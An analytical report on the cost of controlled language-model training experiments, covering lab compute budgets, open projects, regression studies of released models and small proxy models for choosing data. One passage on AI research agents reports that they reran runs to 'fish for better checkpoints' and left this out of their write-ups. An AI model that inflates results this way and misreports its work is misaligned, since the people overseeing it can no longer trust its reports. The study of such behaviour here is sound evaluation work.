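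Researchers who rent their chips may not see prices fall by a third every year. Epoch AI's figure is for chip buyers, in constant 2025 dollars, and the gains were uneven. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Rental prices also depend on scarcity. Anthropic told investors that its short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A university group that needs a few thousand GPUs for one month would also be renting short-term.

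### How companies divide their compute

Frontier companies already run experiments on a very large scale. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which 10%, or roughly $500 million, went to final training runs.

The OpenAI total comes from press reports of documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes a projection for the last quarter. The documents put training compute at $3 billion and research compute at $1 billion, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research. If OpenAI had spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share of final runs about 8%, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on this assumption.

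Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs for the models that OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025. It based the estimate for GPT-4.5 on the size of the cluster and the length of the run. For the other models, it estimated the compute and converted it into dollars with the cost formula. The range for GPT-4o, for example, is 1–5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $16–80 million at $2 per GPU-hour and 35% utilization. GPT-4.5 therefore probably accounts for most of the $500 million.

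Denain and Wu had firmer totals for two Chinese companies, which published their R&D compute spending when they went public. Over four quarters, MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai spent $216 million. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of training models released one quarter later, since companies pay for a model's development before they release it. By their estimate, training accounted for 22.6% of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, but both shares are uncertain. About 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from one video generator, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, but this figure is too low because the total still includes research spending on those models. Z.ai's total covers only rented computing, so its true share is probably below 12.3%.

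The final runs' share of spending also differs from their share of computation. If final runs used chips at 35% utilization and everything else used them at 15%, final runs that accounted for 10% of spending would account for 21% of computation.

Repeating all of OpenAI's 2024 final runs ten times would have cost $5 billion, its entire R&D compute budget, leaving no compute to develop the models. Ten copies would allow a comparison of two recipes with five seeds each. By the formula for the number of seeds, such a study could reliably detect only gaps of at least 1.8 times the spread between seeds, which is worse than many small studies achieve. Running the 147-run grid of recipes and datasets at the size of GPT-4.5 would cost $54 billion. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on all its compute in 2026.

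Companies' compute budgets have since grown enough to make controlled studies feasible at the scale of the 2024 frontier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about seventeenfold in two years, to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval: 1.3 to 2.2 million). About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to R&D. At the median estimate, that half could complete ten runs the size of GPT-4.5 in about 88 days. The runs could be in different data centers because they don't have to exchange data. But if frontier runs grow fivefold per year, a new one will be 25 times as large as GPT-4.5 after two years.

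Anthropic's finances show how easily a company could afford smaller studies. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), which covers the prospectus Anthropic filed that October. Most of this went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers, as Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Even half would be about $25 million a day. At that rate, the 147-run grid would cost about as much as one day of Anthropic's R&D compute at 10²³ FLOP per run, and a little over three months at 10²⁵.

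Spending has risen further since then. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts the company's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is tripling each year.

For a company that is short of chips, the real cost of a study is the value of what else it could have done with them. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that "the market for compute is intensely competitive". In the first half of 2026, the company had $16.3 billion in revenue and used less than $3 billion of compute to serve customers, so it brought in more than $5 on average for each dollar of that compute. If Anthropic had to turn customers away to free the chips, a $24 million study could cost it about $130 million in sales. This figure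 is closer to an upper limit than an estimate, because the customers turned away may bring in less revenue per dollar of compute than the average customer.

### Who could run a public study?

Companies have the compute for such studies, but they also have good reasons to keep the results private. If about 90% of R&D spending goes to finding out what works, a company that publishes an ablation gives rivals some of the findings that most of its R&D budget paid for. According to Denain and Wu, followers already save on experiments by reading papers, picking up rumors, studying a leading model's behavior or training on its output. Anthropic disclosed, for example, that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. Sometimes followers also benefit just from learning that something is possible.

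If copying saves a lot of experimentation, followers should spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs than leaders do. The evidence for this is weak. MiniMax's share is higher than OpenAI's, but much of the difference disappears when its video models are excluded, and Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Companies may keep their results private even if the savings to rivals are modest, because they gain little by publishing.

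Outsiders could learn something without full publication. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic gives figures on how it allocates its compute and plans to give independent evaluators access to internal data. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor such figures, but they wouldn't explain why one training recipe beats another. A company might more readily publish a controlled study of a two-year-old recipe, because the study would need a smaller share of its compute and rivals would probably already know much of the answer.

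The main public alternatives are nonprofit laboratories, open collaborations and publicly funded supercomputers. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, developed Olmo 3. Marin is an open project that plans and documents its training experiments in public. The Swiss developers of Apertus used Alps, a national supercomputer.

The next table shows what each budget would allow if all of it went to one study of eight runs, with four seeds for each of two recipes. Such a study detects a gap between recipes of twice the spread between seeds. The Marin row uses the compute allowance from a test by OpenRSI, a group that measures how well AI agents develop models. The test gives an agent 18,432 H100-hours per attempt at a Marin-based task, which involves models of 550 million to 2.5 billion parameters. The table converts dollar budgets to H100-hours at $2 an hour.

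| Budget | GPU-hours | FLOP per run at 35% utilization | GPU-hours per run compared with GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt at OpenRSI's Marin task | 18,432 | 2.9 × 10²¹ | 1/80,000 |
| SmolLM3, all development | 437,760 | 6.8 × 10²² | 1/3,400 |
| Olmo 3, all development | 8.3 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1/180 |
| Apertus, one realistic run | 8.8 million | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 1/170 |
| Anthropic, half of compute spending, first half of 2026 | 2.2 billion | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 |
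| OpenAI, R&D compute, 2024 | 2.5 billion | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 |

The best-funded open projects could run a modest controlled study in which each run takes about 0.6% of GPT-4.5's GPU-hours, or about 180 times fewer. If frontier scale grows fivefold a year, that difference equals a lag of 3.2 years. GPT-4.5 was trained in 2024, so these projects could replicate experiments at about the frontier scale of 2021, but they would have to give up developing a model for that cycle.

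Time on public supercomputers is also limited, because many fields of science share them. Ten 90-day runs of Apertus, one after another, would occupy its 4,096 GPUs for nearly two and a half years. At $2 per GPU-hour, the runs would cost about $180 million, so a funder would have to treat a replicated study at 70 billion parameters as a major scientific project.

### Would AI researchers ease the constraint?

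AI agents that design, run and analyze experiments would make the labor in a study cheaper, but every test would still need its training run. The possible saving therefore depends on labor's share of the cost. Cottier and colleagues found that research staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4. More recent figures are at or below the low end of that range. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on all its staff in the first three quarters of 2025, and Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of that year. If software had done all of these employees' work for free, the combined compute and staff bill would have fallen by 25% at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai, which is less than one year's improvement in chip prices.

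AI agents could do more than replace staff if they chose better experiments. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether agents could invent a training technique as good as a recent human one. That technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), is a post-training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had not seen the paper that introduced SDPO. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

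Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's achieved 35% of that gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and excluded gains that fell outside the task, the figure fell to 15%, and even that seemed to come from copying known methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

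The agents also handled random variation badly, which matters especially for controlled studies. Both repeated nearly identical runs and kept the lucky results, although their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. If scores vary randomly around a true mean, the best of ten runs is on average 1.5 standard deviations above it, so a useless change appears to help. An agent that does this uses compute to make a result less reliable, and a human then has to check its work.

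Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but neither fully solved the task. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several negative experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas, as well as having them, remains a bottleneck.

This is one test of one post-training method, and the agents are improving fast. Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also see fast progress in their tests of public models, and add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Agents may also be better suited to controlled studies than to invention. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that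 agents make progress where success is easy to verify. Training two specified recipes and comparing their losses is such a task, if someone fixes the number of seeds and the metric in advance.

Pre-training takes too much compute to allow much trial and error, however good the agent is. The 3,000 GPU-hours in Owen and Bye's test would cover about two of Hugging Face's ablations, which each train a 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. A single run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 8 million GPU-hours at 35% utilization.

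Better engineering could lower that cost somewhat. SmolLM3's main run had a utilization of about 20%, and raising it to 35% would have cut the GPU-hours by 43%. Debugging and the forced restart took another tenth of the project's total. An agent that prevented such losses would save about as much as a year and a half of progress in chip prices, but only once, since utilization cannot exceed 100%. Agents could also find experimental designs that need fewer or smaller runs. But agents also run on the same scarce chips, and if they generate ideas faster than people do, there will be more proposals for each large run.

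## What can be inferred from released models without training any?

Developers have already trained hundreds of language models and published their benchmark scores, and analyzing those scores costs almost nothing. Researchers usually fit a regression, a formula that predicts each model's score from its training compute and other recorded features. They then attribute whatever compute can't explain to the quality of the recipe. The models still differ in many ways at once, as Alder and Birch did, but across hundreds of them some of the differences may average out.

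### Compute, release date and developer

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, applied this method to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, and estimated each model's compute with the 6ND rule. Their regression is

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε

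where y is the score as a fraction, corrected for random guessing, and C is the compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that going from 50% to 60% counts as much as going from 90% to 93%. The coefficient β is the gain from ten times as much compute. The term δ has one value for each of three release periods and stands for progress that all developers share. The term ν has one value for each major developer, with the remaining developers grouped by size, and stands for that developer's "secret sauce". The remainder, ε, belongs to the individual model.

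Mertens and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in compute raises log-odds by β = 0.79, enough to lift a model from 50% to 69%. At equal compute, and for the same developer, models from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) score 0.69 log-odds higher than those from the first (October 2022 to September 2023). Dividing this gain by β gives the number of tenfold increases in compute that would have produced it, so the equivalent compute multiplier is 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. The same formula, M = 10^(δ/β), converts each developer or model term δ into a compute multiplier M.

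Mertens and colleagues use a Shapley decomposition to divide the variation in scores among the factors. They add the factors to the regression in every possible order and average how much each one improves the fit, so they don't have to choose which factor to credit first. Compute explains 32% of the variation, the developer 14% and the release period about 7%, which leaves 47% unexplained. These shares describe this sample, in which a model at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as one at the 5th. Compute's share depends on that spread and would be zero if all the models used the same amount.

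The unexplained part is large even among one developer's models. Among the ten main developers, a model at the 90th percentile of ε performs as well as a model at the 10th percentile would with 41 times the compute. Some of this spread does not come from pre-training. Most of the data comes from a Hugging Face leaderboard on which 770 models derive from 211 pre-trained ones, and a fine-tuned variant generally has the same compute figure as its parent. Two variants of one pre-trained model can therefore differ widely in ε.

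Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. The exact shares were 77% for Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best of the last. These are shares of each model's whole score, so they depend on where counting starts, which the published numbers imply is about 10¹⁸ FLOP, the compute of a tiny model. The change from one model to the other is easier to interpret because the starting point cancels out.

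### How sound are the compute figures?

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's size or training data. The regression uses 10^27.6 FLOP, a figure based on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. Epoch AI's estimates of the cluster and the training time imply only 1.0–2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, between 17 and 40 times less. The table shows what the lower figures do to the comparison if the regression's coefficients stay the same. (The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

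| Source of the gain from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Log-odds, as published | Log-odds, with Epoch AI's range |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | +1.7 to +1.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | −0.4 to −0.1 |
| Total | +2.5 | +2.5 |

Compute still accounts for most of the gain, but its share no longer exceeds 100%. GPT-4.5 also no longer looks unusually inefficient.

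Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates are uncertain and repeat the analysis without them. The top model is then DeepSeek-V3, to which they assign 10^25.8 FLOP. The 6ND rule gives this figure if N is all 671 billion of the model's parameters and D is its 14.8 trillion training tokens. But DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only 37 billion parameters for any one token. Counting only those gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 18 times less. DeepSeek-V3 scores 1.8 log-odds above Llama 2 70B. Compute explains 1.5 of that difference with the published figure and about 0.5 with the lower one. The 0.5 is only illustrative, because correcting every mixture-of-experts model would also change the fitted slope. Still, the claim that compute dominates at the frontier depends heavily on how compute is counted.

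Other compute figures are too low. Among the major developers, the least compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell fiftyfold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Mertens and colleagues attribute this drop to shared progress and "secret sauce" in roughly equal parts. But Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining what remained on 94 billion tokens, with the larger model as the teacher. The 10^21.4 FLOP covers only the retraining. Nvidia had trained the larger model on 8 trillion tokens, which takes about 7 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND rule, more than five times the figure for Flan-UL2. The technique is useful to anyone who already has a large model, but it doesn't show that scoring 15% now takes a fiftieth of the compute.

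The 6ND rule also omits the compute used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and learns from its successes. Developers use this method to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten such models, but they did so because their data don't capture the compute that these models use while reasoning. They report that progress at the frontier appears less dependent on scale when the ten are included. Leading developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, so a sample that ends in March 2025 is a poor guide to their current models.

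### Microsoft's sixtyfold advantage

Microsoft's term in the regression is 1.41 log-odds, equivalent to a compute multiplier of 60.5 over small developers. If this effect is causal, a small developer that adopted Microsoft's methods could match its existing scores with about a sixtieth of the compute.

A more likely explanation is that much of Microsoft's compute went uncounted. Its best-known models of the period, the Phi family, were trained partly on text that larger models had written. Graphcore, a chip company, notes in a summary of the Phi-4 paper that Microsoft used compute to produce better training data, and that the student model outperformed its teachers in some domains. Producing such text can take far more compute than training on it. Suppose a teacher with 200 billion parameters writes text for a student with 10 billion. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter,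 or 4 × 10¹¹, while training the student on it takes six per parameter, or 6 × 10¹⁰. If the student trains only on such text and reads it once, the 6ND rule leaves out 87% of the compute, even before counting what it took to train the teacher. Microsoft hasn't published enough to repeat this calculation for Phi, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 60.5 the uncounted compute explains.

Mertens and colleagues wouldn't necessarily object, because they list teacher models as part of the "secret sauce", along with high-quality datasets, fine-tuning strategies and engineering excellence. One number per developer can't separate these factors. A rival could copy a leaked dataset, but it would need years to build a better engineering team and could benefit from a teacher model only if it had one.

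Microsoft's advantage also varies with model size. Mertens and colleagues fitted separate regressions to the smaller and larger models of the major developers. Converting their coefficients gives Microsoft an 18-fold advantage over Google among the smaller models but only 1.2-fold among the larger ones. Over Meta, the advantage falls from 37-fold to 9.5-fold. These figures are rough because each regression covers only 61 models, but an advantage that came from general skill at training should not shrink so much with scale.

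Microsoft AI (2026) released MAI-Thinking-1, which it trained from scratch "without distillation from third-party models" and describes as competitive with models of similar size. A sixtyfold advantage should have put it well ahead. However, this is a weak test, because MAI-Thinking-1 is a reasoning model from a different team, and the comparison controls for size but not compute.

All of these multipliers also depend on β, which has a standard error of 0.19 and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 1.2. If the other coefficients stay fixed, the multiplier for shared progress could range from 4 to 47, and Microsoft's from 16 to 2,600. The slope is lower for the major developers' larger models (0.47) than for their smaller ones (1.10), so using a single β for all sizes is an approximation.

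Selective release may bias β downward. Developers can discard a disappointing small model at little cost, but they are more likely to release a disappointing large one because they have spent more on it. Released small models are then better than small models in general, so extra compute appears to add less than it does. Because each multiplier is calculated by dividing by β, underestimating β makes every multiplier too large.

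### Adding features of the recipe

A more detailed regression can replace the developer's name with facts about the model's architecture and training data. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) did this in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* for 92 open pre-trained models from 2019 to 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They left out fine-tuned models and mixtures of experts. For each model they recorded architectural features, such as the number of layers, how it encodes token positions and the type of attention. They also recorded the shares of web pages, code, books, reference works and academic text in the training data, and the share of English.

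Many developers don't disclose their training data, so Liu and colleagues also generated 5,000 to 10,000 texts from each model without a prompt and used another language model to sort them by type. For models whose training data is known, the share of web-like text in the output had a correlation of 0.92 with the share of web pages in that data.

They then trained decision trees to predict scores on 12 benchmarks, once from only the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and once with the design features added. They tested the predictions on models they had not used to train the trees. The extra features cut the average error by 3–28%. The largest improvement was on Lambada, a test of predicting a passage's last word, where the error fell from 9.5 to 6.9 points. On MMLU, it fell from 4.0 to 3.5 points.

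The share of code in the training data was one of the most informative features. Models trained on more code did better on programming problems but worse on several tests of language and common sense. Liu and colleagues conclude that 15–25% code balances the two. Differences in architecture mattered little, apart from those tied to size. But all 92 models are transformers of the same general type, so this finding covers only small variations on one design.

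A feature can improve predictions of a model's ability without affecting that ability, if it is correlated with a confounder such as release year. For example, after correcting for one form of publication bias, Liu and colleagues found that grouped-query attention was associated with slightly higher scores, by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. In controlled experiments by Bertsch and colleagues, it was one of four features that harmed performance on long documents. Both results can be right because the tests measure different abilities, but grouped-query attention is also more common in newer models, which tend to be better for many reasons.

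Liu and colleagues call their analyses "observational in nature" and write that causal claims require experiments. Their correction for publication bias addresses the tendency of noisy results to look large, but they note that no correction can recover models that developers never released. They also ran a small experiment, training models with 460 million parameters on 10 billion tokens each, with different shares of code and web text. By the cost formula, each run cost about $45. About 8% code gave the best results on language alone, and 15–25% was a reasonable compromise between language and programming, as the regression had suggested. A second prediction, that more web text makes models less truthful, held only in part. They call the experiment preliminary evidence that regressions on released models can guide training decisions.

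Regression on released models is probably most useful for choosing what to test in training runs. Here it narrowed dozens of features down to two questions that cheap runs could test. The evidence about cause comes from those runs, and it covers only small models early in training.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Benchmark scores reflect how much a model was trained for that kind of test, as well as its ability. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studies how developers prepare models for the kind of question in a benchmark, for example by adding question-and-answer text to the pre-training data. This is legitimate, unlike training on the test questions themselves, but it makes scores hard to compare. Since nobody can inspect the training data of most models, the paper proposes giving every model the same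 extra training for the task before testing it.

One study compared 56 pre-trained models from before and after November 2023, around when developers' reports began to describe preparing models for benchmark tasks. At equal compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. After every model was fine-tuned on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 worked mathematics problems for GSM8K, both gaps shrank to half a point, which is within the range of chance.

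Two further experiments support this explanation. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned only the older models, these gained 9 and 22 points over their untouched versions, so practice alone can produce gaps of the observed size. The researchers also changed the format of the questions on two other benchmarks, keeping the required knowledge the same. The newer models had no lead when the score depended on which answer the model assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question, but they led by 11–12 points when the four options appeared as a multiple-choice list.

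These results cast doubt on the 7.5-fold shared progress that Mertens and colleagues estimate by regression. All of that gain appears between their first and second periods, which meet at the start of October 2023. The shared-progress term is 0.70 for the second period and 0.69 for the third. Many developers may have begun to prepare their models for multiple-choice tests around late 2023, which is a simpler explanation than rapid shared progress that then stopped. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report the same problem on MMLU-Pro, the benchmark used in that regression. Refitting the regression to scores after equal practice would show how much of the 7.5-fold gain remains.

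Newer pre-training recipes may still be better even if newer models only match older ones at equal compute after the same fine-tuning. Many of the newer models trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which uses training compute less efficiently, so matching older models at equal compute is some progress. Fine-tuning can also hide a real benefit of pre-training if the pre-training data taught a skill that fine-tuning then teaches to every model.

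*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) later tested the method more widely, fine-tuning 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks to make 1,464 fine-tuned models. On average, two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better in roughly 76% of cases before fine-tuning and 88% after. After fine-tuning, a single underlying factor explained 86% of the variation in scores. For models without instruction training, the loss before fine-tuning predicted the ranking after it, which suggests that the ranking reflects pre-training and isn't merely a product of the fine-tuning. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether benchmarks would rank frontier models as consistently.

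The choice of practice material can greatly affect a model's benchmark score. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its accuracy on 500 competition problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. They propose reinforcement learning on the benchmark's own questions instead. The model first practices on one question with a known answer. On the remaining questions, it is rewarded when its answer matches the majority of its own attempts. Changing the question with the known answer changed the result by less than a point.

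This adjustment removed most of a 27-point gap between a pre-trained mathematics model and its fine-tuned descendants, but the descendants that had learned from a strong teacher kept their lead. Equal practice can therefore correct for familiarity with a test but not for what a model learned from a teacher, so it would probably not settle the case of Microsoft.

### Comparing within a family

Many developers train one recipe at several sizes. Llama 2, for example, comes with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Within such a family the recipe is nearly constant, so differences in score come mostly from compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used this to combine 77 pre-trained models from 21 families in one analysis. They first condensed scores on standard benchmarks into a few general measures of ability.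 The first of these alone captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three about 97%. They then fitted a line for each family,

S = θ log C + ν

where S is the ability, C the compute, θ the family's gain from more compute and ν its starting level. The lines fitted well, with R² above 0.9 for the main measure of ability.

This design gives a cleaner slope than a regression over all models, because a developer's better recipe can't be mistaken for an effect of compute. But it does little to explain why one family's line lies above another's. Families differ in data, architecture and many other ways, and each contributes only one line, so 21 families amount to 21 observations of a recipe. Any problems with the scores also affect the lines. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that Qwen 1.5 looked far better than Llama 2 and Pythia, an older open family, but that the three lines nearly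 coincided once all three had been given the same practice.

Ruan and colleagues instead wanted to predict how larger models would perform on complex tasks, and they predicted GPT-4's results as an agent from those of weaker models. They say that the cost of training models at several scales is unavoidable when choosing pre-training settings. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also predicts performance, by estimating the score that the best post-trained models reach at a given pre-training compute. A developer can use that estimate to set a target score, but it doesn't show which recipe would reach it.

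### The pace of past progress

The same methods underlie widely used estimates of how fast training methods improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses published results on standard sets of text for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It fits a scaling law in which loss falls as parameters and training tokens increase, and in which each parameter and token becomes more effective at a constant rate every year. In the best fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, a compute multiplier of 2.7 a year.

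The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3× to 1.8× a year. That interval assumes the equation has the right form. Across the ten forms that predicted best, it widens to 1.5 to 17.6 months, or 256× to 1.6× a year. Over a decade, the difference between 1.8× and 6.3× a year compounds to a factor of about 280,000.

Ho and colleagues give several reasons for the uncertainty. Data from before 2017 are sparse, and papers prepared and scored the text in different ways. The most basic problem is that compute and methods improved together. A model from 2022 typically had both far more compute and newer methods than one from 2016. Few models combined new methods with little compute, or old methods with a lot, so the two effects are hard to separate. The estimate also includes gains from both better data and better algorithms, because both reduce the number of tokens a model needs.

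Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get around this by measuring the effect of compute within model families. They combined 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one capability scale. They left out distilled models, whose teachers' compute goes uncounted. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models to estimate k, the gain in capability when the natural logarithm of compute rises by one. They attributed the part of the frontier's progress that compute didn't explain to better recipes. Their central estimate is a multiplier of 6 a year, with a range from 1 to 50.

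Most of that range comes from k. The frontier gained 0.55 units of capability a year. If compute grew by a factor g a year, it supplied k × ln g of that gain, and better recipes supplied the rest. Dividing the rest by k and converting back from logarithms gives, in simplified form,

annual multiplier = e^(0.55/k) / g

With compute growing fivefold a year, Llama 2's k of 0.20 gives an estimated pace of progress of 3, the first Llama's 0.18 gives 4, and Llama 3.1's 0.12 gives 20. The study's own estimates are 4, 5 and 20. A lower k raises the estimate in two ways, because it attributes more of the progress to recipes and makes each unit of progress equivalent to more compute. The study found no reason for Llama 3.1's low k. Each k is based on four models, so a few benchmark scores can change the estimated pace of progress severalfold. Retraining old recipes avoids this dependence because the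 researcher can vary compute and recipe separately.

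## Can small models show which training data is better?

If one dataset trains a better small model than another, it will usually train a better somewhat larger model too. In the broadest public test, this was true about four times in five. But which dataset is better can depend on the learning rate, the benchmark and the size of the final model, and public tests have only used models much smaller than frontier models.

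Full-size runs cost too much to repeat for every candidate dataset, so developers use small proxy models. They train one on each dataset with the same architecture and settings, rank the models by held-out loss or benchmark scores, and choose the dataset that produced the best one. This assumes that the datasets would rank in the same order at the final model's size.

DataComp-LM, the earlier standard testbed, relied on the same assumption. Li, Fang and colleagues released it in 2024 to let researchers compare ways of filtering one shared pool of web pages under fixed training and evaluation procedures. It covers models with 412 million to 7 billion parameters, and its best dataset is the DCLM corpus. Magnusson and colleagues point out that its developers did not compare several datasets at the largest scale, so nobody could tell whether a lower-ranked dataset would have performed best there.

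### How often small models pick the right dataset

Magnusson and colleagues trained both small and larger models, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, using 25 data recipes. The recipes include well-known corpora such as C4 and FineWeb-Edu, and variants that leave out code, apply a stricter quality filter or mix two corpora in different proportions. Every full run used 100 training tokens per parameter, five times the compute-optimal ratio.

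In each of the 300 possible pairs of recipes, the one whose 1-billion-parameter models score higher on average across three seeds and ten multiple-choice benchmarks counts as better. A prediction is correct if the small models rank the same recipe higher. Magnusson and colleagues call the share of correct predictions the decision accuracy. Guessing would give 50%.

Models with 150 million parameters reached a decision accuracy of about 80%. By the 6ND rule, each took 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 2% of the compute of a target model, so proxies for all 25 recipes took about half the compute of one target run. Decision accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of compute. An unfinished run of a larger model predicted about as well as a finished run of a smaller one that used the same compute.

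Some of the 60 or so wrong predictions may involve pairs that nearly tied, where chance could have decided the winner even with three seeds. Decision accuracy gives these pairs the same weight as pairs with a large gap, so it doesn't show how much performance a developer would lose by relying on the small models.

Ranking models of a single size can't anticipate a crossover, in which one dataset trails at small sizes but improves faster and overtakes the other. Extrapolation can, at least in principle. Magnusson and colleagues fitted two curves to models of several sizes for each recipe:

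L(C) = A / C^α + E

Acc(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

The first curve predicts the loss on a benchmark from the training compute C, where E is the loss that remains however much compute is used. The second is an S-shaped curve that converts this loss into accuracy. None of the eight versions of this two-step method tested gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking models of one size. The most accurate version missed the true accuracy by 2.6 points on average. That is respectable for a forecast, but it can easily exceed the gap between two datasets. The trends for different datasets often crossed, though it was hard to tell real crossovers from noise.

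Benchmarks differed widely in how well small models predicted them. ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, was predictable with about 100,000 times less compute than the target runs. HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a passage, required far more compute than ARC Easy. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were little better than guessing unless they were based on unfinished runs of the target models.

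Scoring the probability of the correct answer helped here, as it did for Heineman and colleagues. Small models solve almost none of the programming problems in HumanEval and MBPP, so their accuracy ranks datasets no better than chance, but the probabilities they gave to correct programs predicted the better dataset in about 80% of pairs. With this scoring, models trained with 0.01% of the target compute, about enough for 10 million parameters, predicted more than 80% of pairs correctly on five benchmarks. Predictions for two mathematics benchmarks stayed close to chance. When the proxies were nearly as large as the target, plain accuracy was usually the better predictor.

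Magnusson and colleagues used about 820,000 H100-hours, which would cost $1.6 million at $2 an hour. This is about 14 times what the cost formula gives for the published runs at 35% utilization, so either the training was very inefficient or the total includes other work. Even so, the target models are small compared with frontier models. Each target used about 50 times as much compute as its 150-million-parameter proxy, while a frontier run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP uses 700,000 times as much as a target.

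### Does the learning rate decide the winner?

Wang and colleagues object that such tests keep the training recipe fixed, while developers will tune the final run and so need comparisons in which the recipe is retuned for each dataset. Besides the reversal between two versions of DCLM, they found one when comparing mixtures of web text with higher and lower ratings from a quality filter. At a learning rate of 0.003, a mixture with 70% higher-rated text appeared best. With the best learning rate for each mixture, an even split had a loss more than 0.05 lower.

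Tuning every proxy would solve this but would take many more runs. To find the best settings for their larger models, Wang and colleagues searched a grid of 72 combinations of learning rate, batch size and weight decay (a setting that keeps parameters small). To avoid tuning each proxy, they propose training them all at a learning rate between 0.000001 and 0.00001, which is 10 to 100 times lower than usual.

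The reasoning extends their explanation of the DCLM reversal, in which a single training step changes the held-out loss by approximately

−ηa + (η²/2)b

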